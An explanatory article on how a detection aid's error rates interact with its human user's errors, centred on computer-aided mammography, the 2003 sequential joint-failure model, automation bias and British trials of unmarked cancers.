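# How a detection system's error rates change the errors of the people who use it

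## A reader, a detection aid and the ways they fail

A detection aid is a machine that marks, scores or sounds an alarm for possible targets and leaves the decision to a person. Radiologists use such aids to look for tumours, airport staff to look for weapons in luggage, and pilots to watch for other aircraft. Engineers can measure the machine's error rates by running it alone on cases with known answers. The errors of the person using it are harder to predict, because people adapt to their tools. If the machine becomes more sensitive or more dependable, the person may search differently, and the two together may do better or worse than the machine's new error rates suggest.

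### One reader and one mammogram

A radiologist examines a mammogram, an X-ray image of a woman's breasts, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists call the person who makes this decision the reader, and here the term covers anyone who makes the final decision with a machine's output in view, such as a luggage screener. Pattern-recognition software has already marked the spots on a digital copy of the mammogram that resemble cancer. Tools of this kind have been available since 1998. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Computer Aided Detection*. The reader first examines the image without the marks, then turns them on, checks whether she has overlooked anything and revises her decision if necessary. The marks are meant to compensate for lapses of attention, and the reader still has to judge whether a marked spot is cancer.

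Suppose the woman has cancer. The machine is right if it marks the place where the cancer is, even if it marks harmless places as well, and wrong if it marks nothing or only harmless places. The reader is right if she recalls the woman. Four things can then happen:

- The machine marks the cancer and the reader recalls the woman.
- The machine marks the cancer, but the reader takes the spot for harmless tissue and sends the woman home.
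- The machine fails to mark the cancer and the reader finds it anyway.
- The machine fails to mark the cancer and the reader does not recall the woman either.

Only the reader's decision affects the patient, so the pair fails whenever the reader fails, and a machine error that the reader corrects does the patient no harm. The same four combinations exist for a healthy woman, but here the machine is right only if it leaves the image unmarked, and the reader is right if she does not recall the woman.

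(Even "right" has a wrinkle in it. A reader can recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot somewhere else in the image, and most studies would count that as a success. When Alberdi and colleagues went back through several thousand reading reports from a British trial, about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were of this sort, with or without the computer.)

The reader's conditional failure probabilities matter most for forecasting. These are her chances of erring when the machine is right and when it is wrong. If the two are equal, her success does not depend, on average, on whether the machine succeeds. Usually they differ, partly because the machine influences her and partly because some cancers are hard for both to detect.

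### A thousand women

The counts below are invented, but they resemble those in real screening, where fewer than 1% of the women have cancer and designers accept many false marks so that the aid misses few cancers.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine marks the case | 7 | 496 | 503 |
| Machine leaves the case unmarked | 1 | 496 | 497 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, here 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. The machine misses one cancer (a miss, or false negative) and marks 496 women who have no cancer (false alarms, or false positives). Its sensitivity, the share of targets it marks, is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Its specificity, the share of target-free cases it leaves unmarked, is 496 out of 992, or 50%.

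The machine scores each suspicious spot and marks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold might catch the eighth cancer but also put marks on the images of another 200 healthy women. A better algorithm could reduce both missed cancers and false marks. Either change could be described as making the machine "more sensitive", but a reader would probably notice the difference, since a lower threshold gives her more marks and a better algorithm may give her fewer.

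The table also shows that the overall share of correct outputs is nearly worthless as a measure when targets are rare. This machine is right for 503 of 1,000 women, and a machine that never marked anything would be right for 992. The absence of a mark is more informative than a mark, so readers have reason to pay attention to it. A mark raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to about 1.4%, while the absence of one lowers the chance to about 0.2%, a quarter of what it was.

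The reader also has misses and false alarms. The chance that she fails to recall a woman with cancer may be well over 10%, according to *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), which models the reader and the machine as one system with two fallible parts.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the manufacturer releases a version that misses half as many cancers. The direct effect is the change in joint errors that the machine's new error rates would cause if the reader's conditional failure probabilities stayed the same. The indirect effect is the further change that occurs because the reader behaves differently with the new version. A fixed-reader forecast counts only the direct effect. It allows for the machine's influence on the reader, but assumes that she will respond to right and wrong outputs exactly as she did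 when she was last measured.

Another invented example shows how much this can matter. Among 100,000 women with the prevalence in the table, 800 have cancer. The old machine marks 700 of these cancers and misses 100. Suppose the reader misses 20% of the cancers the machine marks and 60% of those it does not. She then misses 140 marked cancers and 60 unmarked ones, or 200 in all. The new machine marks 750 and misses 50. If her miss rates stay the same, as the fixed-reader forecast assumes, she will miss 150 marked cancers and 30 unmarked ones, or 180 in all, and 20 more women will get their diagnosis in time.

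But if readers come to trust unmarked images and miss 80% of the unmarked cancers, the total is 190 and half the gain has gone. If their general vigilance slips as well, so that they miss 24% of the marked cancers, the total is 220, worse than before the improvement. The reverse can happen too. Readers who take the new machine's marks more seriously, and miss only 16% of the marked cancers, bring the total down to 150 if nothing else changes. (The 2003 model puts this arithmetic into an equation.)

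The boundary between direct and indirect effects is partly a matter of choice. Strigini and colleagues count readers' gradual learning as a direct change, along with changes such as a new mix of patients, and use "indirect" only for changes in the reader triggered by a change in the machine or the patients. For forecasting, it is simpler to separate machine from person and count as indirect everything the reader does differently because the machine changed, whether at once or over months.

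There is some reason to hold the reader fixed when a change affects only the machine's misses, but much less when the threshold changes. Cancers are rare and the machine misses few of them, so, as Strigini and colleagues point out, readers may not see enough machine misses to notice that the rate has fallen. By the table's figures, a reader who gets through 5,000 cases meets about five cancers that the machine failed to mark. With the new version she meets two or three, and she will never learn about some of these. But she also sees about 2,500 marked healthy women in the same 5,000 cases, so she would notice a large change in false alarms, such as one caused by a new threshold. The argument for holding the reader fixed also fails if the hospital tells its readers that the new version is better.

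### What a reader may do differently

As a detection aid improves, its reader may learn that unmarked images are nearly always normal and spend less time searching them. This is not necessarily bad for their combined performance, because the reader could spend the time saved on harder images. But it also makes the reader less likely to catch the abnormalities that the aid misses.

Marks may also change where readers look. A false mark draws attention to healthy tissue, and many false marks can leave a reader with less time and patience for the rest of the image, causing the reader to miss cancers there. Alberdi and colleagues report supporting evidence from a laboratory study in which Zheng's group had seven radiologists read images with different rates of missing and false marks. When the marking was poorer, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unmarked areas. The same mechanism should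 work in reverse, so a machine with fewer false alarms may make its readers more sensitive even if its own sensitivity doesn't change.

Readers can also give the wrong weight to a mark or to its absence. Officially a mark means only "look here", but in practice readers treat it as an opinion about what they are looking at. One radiologist said of a marked spot that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Readers hesitating over an ambiguous spot have likewise taken the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall the patient, despite an explicit warning in the device's labelling. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision software, calls this habit "AI Omission Trust". Readers can also give a true mark too little weight when it appears among several that are obviously false.

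A subtler version of this failure can occur even when the reader follows the rules. A reader who knows that she will see the machine's marks later may lean towards "no recall" in her first, unaided judgement of a doubtful case, because she expects a second chance. If no mark appears, she keeps to that decision, though she would have recalled the woman without the machine. Alberdi and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and doubt that instructions could prevent it.

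Skill changes more slowly. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge described industrial control operators who lost the practice they needed for when the automation failed. Readers can also gain skill by learning which kinds of target their machine tends to miss. That would be the most useful reaction, but a reader most easily recognises the machine's failures on cases she can judge well without it, where she needs the least help.

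Finally, a reader may ignore the aid. People often lose trust in an aid quickly after seeing it make errors, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on imperfect aids, suggests that this happens because they expected it to be flawless. Ignoring an aid is sensible if it is bad, but a reader who ignores a good one loses its benefit and may do worse than with no aid at all, since its marks can distract even someone who has decided to ignore them.

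### Bias, complacency, compliance and reliance

Researchers have two terms for relying too much on a machine and do not always distinguish them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of examining the case oneself. Complacency is checking a machine less than its actual failure rate warrants. A reader who skims the unmarked images because the machine is "usually right" is complacent. A reader who examines an image thoroughly, finds a worrying shadow and then dismisses it because the machine left it unmarked shows automation bias, even though she checked everything she should have. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that researchers have mostly treated the two separately and links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

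Automation bias produces errors of commission, where the person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some researchers define the bias by its result, as any situation in which people make more errors with the machine than without it. Bias defined this way is easier to measure, but the definition groups distraction with misplaced trust, even though the two need different remedies. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that calling operators "complacent" blames them for what is often a fault in the design. Some reduction in checking is also reasonable when a machine seldom fails, so nobody can call a reader complacent without first working out how much checking the failure rate justifies.

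The other pair of terms, compliance and reliance, does not imply that the person is making a mistake. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer defines compliance as acting when the machine raises an alarm, and reliance as refraining from action or search when it is silent. How much of either is rational depends on the machine's error rates and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Two scenes in *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, show the difference. In one, a nurse's compliance has dropped sharply after weeks of false alarms, and she reflexively dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she judges to be stable. In the other, a novice relies too much on the system and puts off reporting a patient's slow decline because it has not flagged anything. A single measure of "trust" would not distinguish compliance from reliance, and a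 change in the machine may affect one without the other.

### Buyers, tuners and regulators

Anyone who chooses between machines by their standalone accuracy is making a fixed-reader forecast, usually without knowing it. A hospital that buys the more sensitive of two products assumes that its radiologists will search equally well with either. The extra sensitivity may also do little for patients if it only helps the machine mark cancers that readers seldom miss anyway. Engineers who set the threshold face the same difficulty. Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that when a person monitors signals with a computer's help, the best setting for the computer alone is not always the best for the pair. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini warned in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) that common methods of assessment can overlook cases in which the aid makes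 decisions worse, so a trial may not reveal the harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears such devices for sale, does not accept standalone accuracy as sufficient for the class that includes mammogram markers. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, restates the rule that manufacturers must show that the device improves readers' performance. It describes a "complex relationship" between the device's output and the clinician, in which even the number and shape of the marks may matter. Cancer is so rare in ordinary screening that a field trial needs a very large number of patients, so manufacturers may instead test readers on collections with extra cancers. Readers in such a study expect to find something, and the guidance acknowledges that the extra cancers will probably change how they perform.

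The evidence for updated devices can be weaker. Under the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), a detailed description of the old and new versions may reduce the testing needed for some modified detection aids, including those that look for lung nodules and colon polyps. If the reader study is omitted, the case for the new version rests on how readers performed with the old one.

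In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. One argument in the petition was that radiologists readily detect changes in a device that could affect its safety. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA rejected this argument because the patient's true condition may not be known until after the device's output has led to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a physician often cannot tell a true mark from a false one without a biopsy.

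## The 2003 model of mammogram reading with computer prompts

A clinical trial can measure how well radiologists read a set of mammograms with a particular detection aid. Hospitals and manufacturers usually want to know how well radiologists will do with the aid in a clinic with a different mix of cancers, or after the software improves. Strigini and two colleagues at City University in London treated this as a reliability problem. Engineers often predict how a system will fail from the failure rates of its parts, and the researchers tried to do the same for a radiologist and the software that puts marks, or prompts, on her images. Their paper deals only with missed cancers, so the probabilities in their model all refer to women who have cancer.

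### Two searchers side by side

The model they considered first follows the official procedure, in which the reader examines the image alone and then looks at the prompts. She and the machine both search for the cancer, and if either finds it, she judges whether it looks malignant. Strigini and colleagues call this "parallel detection". The pair can miss a cancer in two ways. Either both overlook it, or at least one notices it and the reader takes it for harmless tissue. Let m be the chance that the machine misses the cancer, d the chance that the reader overlooks it, and c the chance that she misjudges a cancer she is looking at. If these failures are independent, then

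joint failure = m·d + (1 − m·d)·c

Suppose a reader overlooks 10% of cancers, the machine fails to prompt 10% of those she overlooks, and she misjudges 10% of the cancers she notices or is prompted to look at. Alone, she would miss 19% of cancers. With the machine, she would miss 10.9%, and nearly all of these would be misjudgements, which the prompts are not meant to prevent.

This model is attractive because nobody has to study the reader and the machine together. The manufacturer can measure m by running the software alone, and there are plenty of data on how radiologists perform without it. But the formula works only if the failures are independent, and Strigini and colleagues did not expect them to be.

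Their doubt came from earlier work on software. Builders of critical systems sometimes have two teams write separate programs for the same job, hoping that the programs will not fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, explain why this hope is only partly justified. Some situations are harder to program for than others, whoever writes the program, so even teams that never communicate tend to produce programs that fail on the same ones. They expect some shared failures even when the two programs use different measurements, such as temperature and pressure in a reactor's protection system. The second program still helps, but less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

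The same reasoning applies to a faint tumour in dense tissue. Suppose that nine in ten cancers are easy, and that the machine misses 7% of these and the reader overlooks 5%. On the difficult tenth, the machine misses 41% and the reader, whose figures are invented here, overlooks 50%. On average, the machine misses 10.4% of cancers and the reader overlooks 9.5%. Multiplying these averages gives just under 1%, but both fail on about 2.4% of cancers because most of their joint failures occur in the difficult tenth. The difference of about 1.4 percentage points is the covariance between their failure probabilities across cases. It is positive when the same cancers are hard for both. A buyer should hope for a negative covariance, which would occur if the machine did best where the reader did worst.

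Data from a British trial later supported this. Fifty readers examined 60 cancers and 120 normal cases, both with and without prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, found that the readers' errors were strongly correlated with the machine's even when the readers saw no prompts, so the machine's influence cannot have been the only cause of the correlation.

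Parallel detection has two further problems. First, d and c are hard to measure, because a radiologist does not necessarily notice a spot and then classify it, and an observer cannot see where one step ends and the other begins. Second, she may judge a spot differently because the machine has marked it. Her misjudgement rate with the machine would then differ from her rate without it, and the data on unaided readers would be of little use.

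### The sequential model

Strigini and colleagues therefore turned to a model that assumes much less. The machine processes the image, the reader sees the image and the marks, and she decides. Nothing in the model restricts how the marks affect her. It needs only the machine's miss probability m and the two conditional failure probabilities of the reader: a, the chance that she misses the cancer when the machine has marked it, and b, the chance that she misses it when the machine has not. The joint failure probability F is then

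F = a(1 − m) + b·m

The equation is true by definition for any reader and any machine. It requires assumptions only when someone measures a, b and m in one place and uses them in another. Since all three vary from one cancer to the next, the model divides the cancers into classes of similar difficulty, applies the equation to each class, and adds up the results, weighted by how common each class is. The paper's example has two classes, with invented figures that the paper describes as realistic in order of magnitude.

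| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Machine misses the cancer (m) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader misses it when the machine marks it (a) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader misses it when the machine does not (b) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Joint failure (F) | 0.143 | 0.605 |

The joint failure probability in the clinic, where a tenth of the cancers are difficult, is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605, or 0.189. It was 0.235 in the imaginary trial that produced these estimates, because a fifth of the cancers there were difficult. Applying the trial figure to the clinic would be too pessimistic, even though the reader and the machine are the same in both.

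The designers can now cut the machine's misses tenfold on either easy or difficult cancers. The cut on difficult cancers lowers the joint failure probability from 0.189 to 0.171, while the cut on easy cancers lowers it only to 0.187, even though easy cancers are nine times as common and the machine currently misses more of them (63 against 41 in every 1,000 cancers).

### The importance index and the floor

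The reason is the gap between a and b. On easy cancers the reader misses 14% when the machine is right and 18% when it is wrong, so it hardly matters to her result which of the two happens. On difficult cancers her miss rate jumps from 40% to 90%. Strigini and colleagues call this gap, t = b − a, the importance index of the machine, and with it the equation becomes

F = a + m·t

For a fixed reader, this is a straight line with slope t that meets the vertical axis at a, where the machine misses nothing. No improvement in the machine can bring joint failures below a unless the reader changes too. In the example this minimum is 0.166, the average of a over both classes, so even a perfect machine would prevent only about 23 of the 189 misses per 1,000 cancers. The tenfold improvement on difficult cancers already prevents about 18.

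Forecasts that overlook the floor can be badly wrong. Alberdi and colleagues used the British trial data to calculate the most that prompts could have helped. Without prompts, the readers made 741 wrong decisions out of 2,994 on women with cancer, a miss rate of 24.7%. In 314 of these, the machine had marked the cancer correctly. If the readers had recalled all 314 and made no new mistakes, their miss rate would have fallen to 14.3%. This amounts to setting a to zero. In the trial, prompts made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity. Readers still missed cancers that the machine had marked, and they made some errors with prompts that they had not made without them. An earlier study by Warren Burhenne's group used a similar method to estimate that prompting could prevent up to 77% of misses. Alberdi and colleagues note in their later handbook chapter that work by this group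 helped to win FDA approval for such tools.

When there are several classes, the averages of m and t are not enough to predict joint failures. The full formula is

F = average a + (average m × average t) + covariance of m and t

In the example the three terms are 0.166, 0.009 and 0.014. The covariance is larger than the product of the averages because the machine fails most often on the cancers where its failure most increases the reader's chance of error. A designer who knew only the average miss rate and the average importance index would expect a joint failure probability of about 0.175, but the actual probability is about 0.189.

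This suggests that designers could make the machine more sensitive to the kinds of cancer readers tend to miss and accept lower sensitivity elsewhere, even if its average accuracy did not improve. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues recommends this and adds that it might also let designers cut the number of false marks. Alberdi and colleagues also consider tuning the machine to each reader. They are wary of designs that imitate human experts, because these may help most reliably on the cases where experts need the least help.

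Strigini and colleagues point out a problem with using t to choose where to improve. A large t may mean that the machine's marks help the reader a great deal, but it may also mean that the class mixes cancers that are easy for both to detect with cancers that are hard for both. Suppose half the cancers in a class are easy and half are hard, and the reader ignores the machine completely. She misses 10% of the easy cancers and 90% of the hard ones, while the machine misses 5% and 80%. Across the whole class, a = 0.24, b = 0.85 and t = 0.61, which makes the machine look very important. If the machine's misses were cut tenfold, the fixed-reader forecast would be a fall in joint failures from 50% to about 27%. The actual figure would stay at 50% because the reader ignores the machine, and a would rise to 0.48 because the marked cancers would include many more hard ones.

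For this reason the authors suggest that "coherence index" might be a better name for t, since it shows how closely the reader's success follows the machine's but not why. Finer classes would help, but they may require larger trials than anyone can run. The index also doesn't measure how much better the reader performs with the machine than without it. It is zero for a reader who disregards the machine, even if the marks distract her.

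### Letting the reader change

So far a and b have stayed fixed while m changed. Strigini and colleagues warn that this is safe only for small changes, because readers who sense that the machine has become more dependable may unconsciously pay less attention. Their paper does not put this possibility into the equation, but it is easy to do. If a and b depend on m, then

F(m) = a(m)·(1 − m) + b(m)·m

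and the product rule gives

dF/dm = (b − a) + (1 − m)·a′ + m·b′

where a′ and b′ are the rates at which a and b change as m rises. The first term is the direct effect, the slope of the straight line. The other two terms are the indirect effect, provided that the classes are fine enough for a and b to change only when the reader does. An improvement is a fall in m, so it prevents misses only if the whole expression is positive. If readers relax as the machine gets better, a and b go up as m goes down, which makes a′ and b′ negative and reduces the benefit. If readers instead take the marks more seriously, a falls along with m, and the benefit is larger than the fixed-reader forecast.

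A small drop in vigilance could cancel the improvement on difficult cancers. The break-even figures here use the 2003 paper's numbers but do not appear in it. The improvement lowers the joint failure probability by 0.0184. Readers do not know in advance which cancers are easy, so if they become less vigilant, they will probably do so on every image. Easy cancers that the machine has marked make up 0.9 × 0.93, or 83.7%, of all cancers. Dividing 0.0184 by 0.837 gives 0.022, so the whole gain is lost if a, the probability that readers miss one of these cancers, rises from 0.14 to about 0.162 and nothing else changes. In a group of 1,000 women with cancer, the readers would have to miss 18 more of the 837 easy cancers that the machine marks. A trial would need to be large to detect a change of this size.

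The improvement on easy cancers is far more fragile. Raising *a* from 0.14 to 0.1425 on those cancers is enough to cancel it.

A rise in b does less harm, because b applies only to the cancers that the machine misses. Its weight in the equation is m, so as m approaches zero, F approaches a, whatever the value of b. Readers' miss rate on the easy cancers that the machine leaves unmarked would have to rise from 18% to 47% to cancel the improvement on difficult cancers. A rise in b on the difficult cancers could not cancel the gain, because the machine misses only 4.1% of them after the improvement. If readers then missed all of these unmarked cancers, instead of 90%, the joint failure probability would rise by only 0.0004.

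As the machine improves, the total number of missed cancers depends less on b and more on how well the reader judges the cancers the machine has marked. This is slightly at odds with the usual worry about complacency, which concerns b: that people will stop catching the machine's mistakes. That worry is still serious for the women whose cancers the machine misses, and for any hospital that keeps a radiologist in the process to catch such errors.

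Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe how a more sensitive machine could make a reader worse at judging cancers it has marked correctly. Designers often make a machine more sensitive by letting it mark more spots, and the extra false marks can distract the reader or lead her to dismiss a true one. This could happen without any complacency, even if she doesn't trust the machine at all.

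The same paper describes a sensible reason why b could rise. A screening programme can handle only so many recalls. If good prompts lead a reader to recall more women, she may compensate by demanding stronger evidence before recalling a woman for an unmarked spot. She then misses some cancers she would have caught without the machine, even if she misses fewer in total. It would be odd to call this overreliance, and telling her to be more careful might not help.

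### Would readers notice?

Strigini and colleagues argue that the straight line might still hold in practice because machine misses are rare. Their example can be used to test this argument. In 5,000 cases at a prevalence of 0.8%, the old machine misses 4.2 cancers on average, and the one improved on difficult cancers misses 2.7. By chance, the old machine would miss two or fewer in about one in five batches of that size. Even a reader who somehow learned of every machine miss could not use her own experience to tell the two versions apart with any confidence.

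The argument is sound within limits, but it does not apply to a lower threshold, because readers would notice the extra false alarms. It also does not apply to a trial like the British one, where a third of the cases are cancers and readers therefore encounter the machine's misses much more often. The paper therefore recommends measuring a and b in ordinary use.

Rarity also has a less comforting side. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues questions the common view that readers stop being misled by a machine once they have enough experience with it. Since unmarked images are nearly always normal, a reader may instead come to rely more on the absence of marks over several years with the same version of the software. In this case b rises while m stays where it was, and the figures that the hospital measured at the start are out of date before anyone installs an update. (A few British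 experiments tried to measure b directly, using cancers that the computer had failed to mark.)

Strigini and colleagues anticipated the objection that the equation cannot predict anything if a and b can move whenever m does, and that only large trials under realistic conditions can. They reply that such trials may be impossible to carry out, and that the model at least lets an analyst use whatever people already know about how users respond to their machines. If studies of similar tasks suggest how far readers' error rates might move, the analyst can enter a range instead of a single value. Suppose those studies suggest that a on easy cancers could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.17 after the improvement on difficult cancers. The joint failure probability could then be anywhere from 0.171 to 0.196. Since it was 0.189 before, the new machine will probably help but might do harm, and the next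 thing to measure is how readers handle easy cancers that the machine has marked.

This seems a fair defence of the model as a way of organising evidence, but the model cannot replace evidence. The equation does not determine the size of a′ and b′, or even their signs.

### Multiplying error rates in 2026

The assumption that the 2003 paper rejected is still in use. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) objects to a safety test for AI in scientific laboratories whose developers judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. It argues that an AI model can be useful as a second inspector even if it would be a poor sole inspector. In its example, a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and the paper multiplies these rates to get a joint failure rate of 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half of the hazards,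 the same method gives 15%.

In the sequential model, this multiplication sets a to zero, meaning that the researcher acts on every correct warning. It sets b to the researcher's miss rate when working alone, meaning that the researcher searches just as carefully when the AI gives no warning. Small departures from these assumptions matter a good deal. If the researcher dismisses one correct warning in ten and misses half of the hazards that the AI does not flag, the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 22%, which is worse than the researcher's 20% miss rate when working alone.

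Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people's willingness to check and act on the AI's prompts, which complacency can affect, and that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong outputs. The paper also calls for safety tests that measure how far human and AI errors coincide. Yet it maintains that an AI adviser's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, since software doesn't get tired. This is reasonable for lapses, but it doesn't cover hazards that are hard for anyone to recognise. The figures in the paper's table make no allowance for such hazards or for complacency.

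Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use a version of the assumption more cautiously. In their baseline setting, they treat the human's and the AI's judgements as independent once it is known whether the patient has the disease, on the grounds that neither has seen the other's answer. They concede that this may not hold in many real deployments, and their main results do not need it. But not seeing the other's answer makes the two independent only on a given case. Across patients with the same disease, some cases are harder for both, so their judgements can still be correlated.

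Their own data show how much this can matter. In one of the clinical studies they analyse, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of lesions in the bowel before seeing an AI tool's opinion. The endoscopists were wrong in 2,449 of 10,580 readings and the AI in 2,865. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 660 readings. In fact both were wrong in 1,371. (These counts pool the different diagnoses, so they are only a rough test of the assumption.)

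A larger comparison outside medicine gives a similar result and also shows what happens to a and b when people see the AI's work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. It counted the majority answer of three people as the human answer. Without help, people were wrong on 37.5% of the items and the AI model Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13% of the items, but both were wrong on 22%.

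Other participants saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, before giving their own. On items that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, human accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without, so b was higher with help. On items that Sonnet got right, human accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with help, so a was lower. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the help caused the differences. Overall, human accuracy was almost the same, 61.7% with help and 62.5% without, because Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the items, enough for the higher b to roughly cancel the lower a. With a model that was wrong on only 5% of items, the same shifts in a and b would have raised human accuracy by about six percentage points, assuming that people responded to the better model as they did to this one.

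## British experiments on cancers the computer failed to mark

Using the joint-failure equation requires an estimate of how often readers miss the cancers that the machine failed to mark. This is hard to measure because a good machine misses few cancers. The City University group found too few machine misses in the records of the British trial mentioned earlier, so it assembled a set of mammograms in which the machine missed most of the cancers. Readers did so badly on this set that the group ran another experiment to find out why.

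### A trial with no average effect

In British breast screening, two people commonly read each mammogram. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial meant to show whether a radiographer, or someone else less qualified than a radiologist, could be the second reader with help from the R2 ImageChecker, then the market leader among marking tools. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each read all 180 cases twice, once with the machine's prompts on a printed sheet and once without them, in random order and at least a week apart. Routine screening had caught 40 of the 60 cancers and missed the other 20, which a panel of radiologists later classed as errors by the original readers.

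The 95% confidence interval for the readers' sensitivity ran from 76% to 80% in both conditions, and their specificity also barely changed. Taylor and colleagues also gave 35 readers a second set of films chosen to favour the computer. It contained 44 cancers, each of which a reader had previously missed, and the team had preferred cancers that the computer marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

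Readers did not simply ignore the prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, tested this on the first set by looking at readers who changed their minds about the same woman between the two sessions. For women with cancer, readers did so in 422 of 2,988 pairs of readings. When the computer had marked the cancer, the decision with prompts was better 147 times and worse 113 times. When the computer had missed it, the decision with prompts was better 73 times and worse 89 times. Many of these changes are probably noise, since experts often change their minds on a second look, but noise should not depend on whether the computer had marked the cancer, and the association was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027).

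Readers missed 12.4% of the cancers the machine had marked when they saw its prompts and 14.0% when they did not. For cancers the machine had not marked, they missed 59.4% with prompts and 57.1% without. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is significant. The figures for machine misses rest on only 15 cancers, and each of the trial's three sets contained only one or two cancers on which the machine had placed no marks at all.

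### Twenty missed cancers

To get a better estimate, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 new cases from the manufacturer's collection for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty of the women had cancer. The computer had marked 10 of the cancers correctly and missed 20. Of the 20 missed cancers, 11 were "wrongly marked", with marks only on harmless places, and 9 were "unmarked", with no marks anywhere on the image.

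In Study 1, 20 readers who had taken part in the trial read these cases once, with prompts. The researchers planned no comparison group because they only wanted to know how often readers err when the computer's prompts are wrong. But the readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial, where readers also had prompts. Either the missing marks had misled them or these cancers were too faint for anyone to find. To find out which, Study 2 had 19 other readers read the same cases without prompts, and they recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

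| Share of correct decisions | With prompts (Study 1) | Without prompts (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correctly marked cancers | 81% | 90% |
| 11 wrongly marked cancers | 53% | 66% |
| 9 unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% |
| 12 marked healthy women | 92% | 87% |
| 18 unmarked healthy women | 94% | 88% |

The differences were statistically significant for unmarked and wrongly marked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones. Readers with prompts did slightly better on healthy women, with a specificity of 90% against 86% without prompts, but this difference was significant only for the unmarked images.

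Six senior readers from Study 2 looked at all 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding these six, sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without. For the remaining unmarked cancers, it was 33% with prompts and 54% without, and for the wrongly marked ones, it was 55% with prompts and 67% without. All three differences were still significant.

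"Invisible" may be too strong a word. The percentages before and after the exclusion imply that readers without prompts had recalled these six women about 45% of the time, and readers with prompts less than 20%. Perhaps some unaided readers saw a trace of the cancer, or recalled the women because of a harmless spot elsewhere. Leaving these cases out makes the apparent harm smaller, so the exclusion cannot have produced it.

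It is less clear that the readers were wrong to rely on the absence of prompts. In the invented population of 1,000 women used earlier, the machine leaves 496 healthy women and one woman with cancer unmarked. If prompts lower the recall rate for unmarked healthy women from 12% to 6%, about 30 of them avoid further tests. If prompts also lower the chance of catching the unmarked cancer from 54% to 33%, about 0.2 more cancers are missed. That is one extra missed cancer for every 140 or so healthy women spared a recall. The ratio would be less favourable in ordinary screening, where readers already recall fewer healthy women. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, reported a specificity of 97.4% for double reading, which left few false recalls to prevent. Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on the absence of marks could be rational,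 and say that the consequences for patients are unclear.

### The error rate readers expected

According to the 2004 paper, the computer had failed to mark between 27% and 35% of the cancers in the trial's sets. In Study 1 it missed 67%. The researchers did not tell the readers about the higher miss rate and tried to hide it by keeping the size of the set and the number of correctly marked cancers close to what the readers had seen before, and by including only a few more cancers than the trial's largest set.

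Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the machine had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Eight thought the new set had no more cancers than the old sets, and eight found the cases no harder to read. Five said the prompts had been more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

The drop in false alarms that these five noticed was real. The paper gives the machine's specificity on the new set as 27%, which would be in line with the trial, but its own list of cases shows 18 of the 30 healthy women unmarked, which is 60%. The machine put false marks on the other 12, compared with 29 to 34 healthy women in each of the trial's sets. So on the new set it missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, much as if someone had raised its threshold. Half of those who answered welcomed the drop in false alarms. They could not check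 the misses, because nobody told them which women had cancer. A reader who judges a machine by the errors she can see may therefore come to trust it more when it is missing more cancers.

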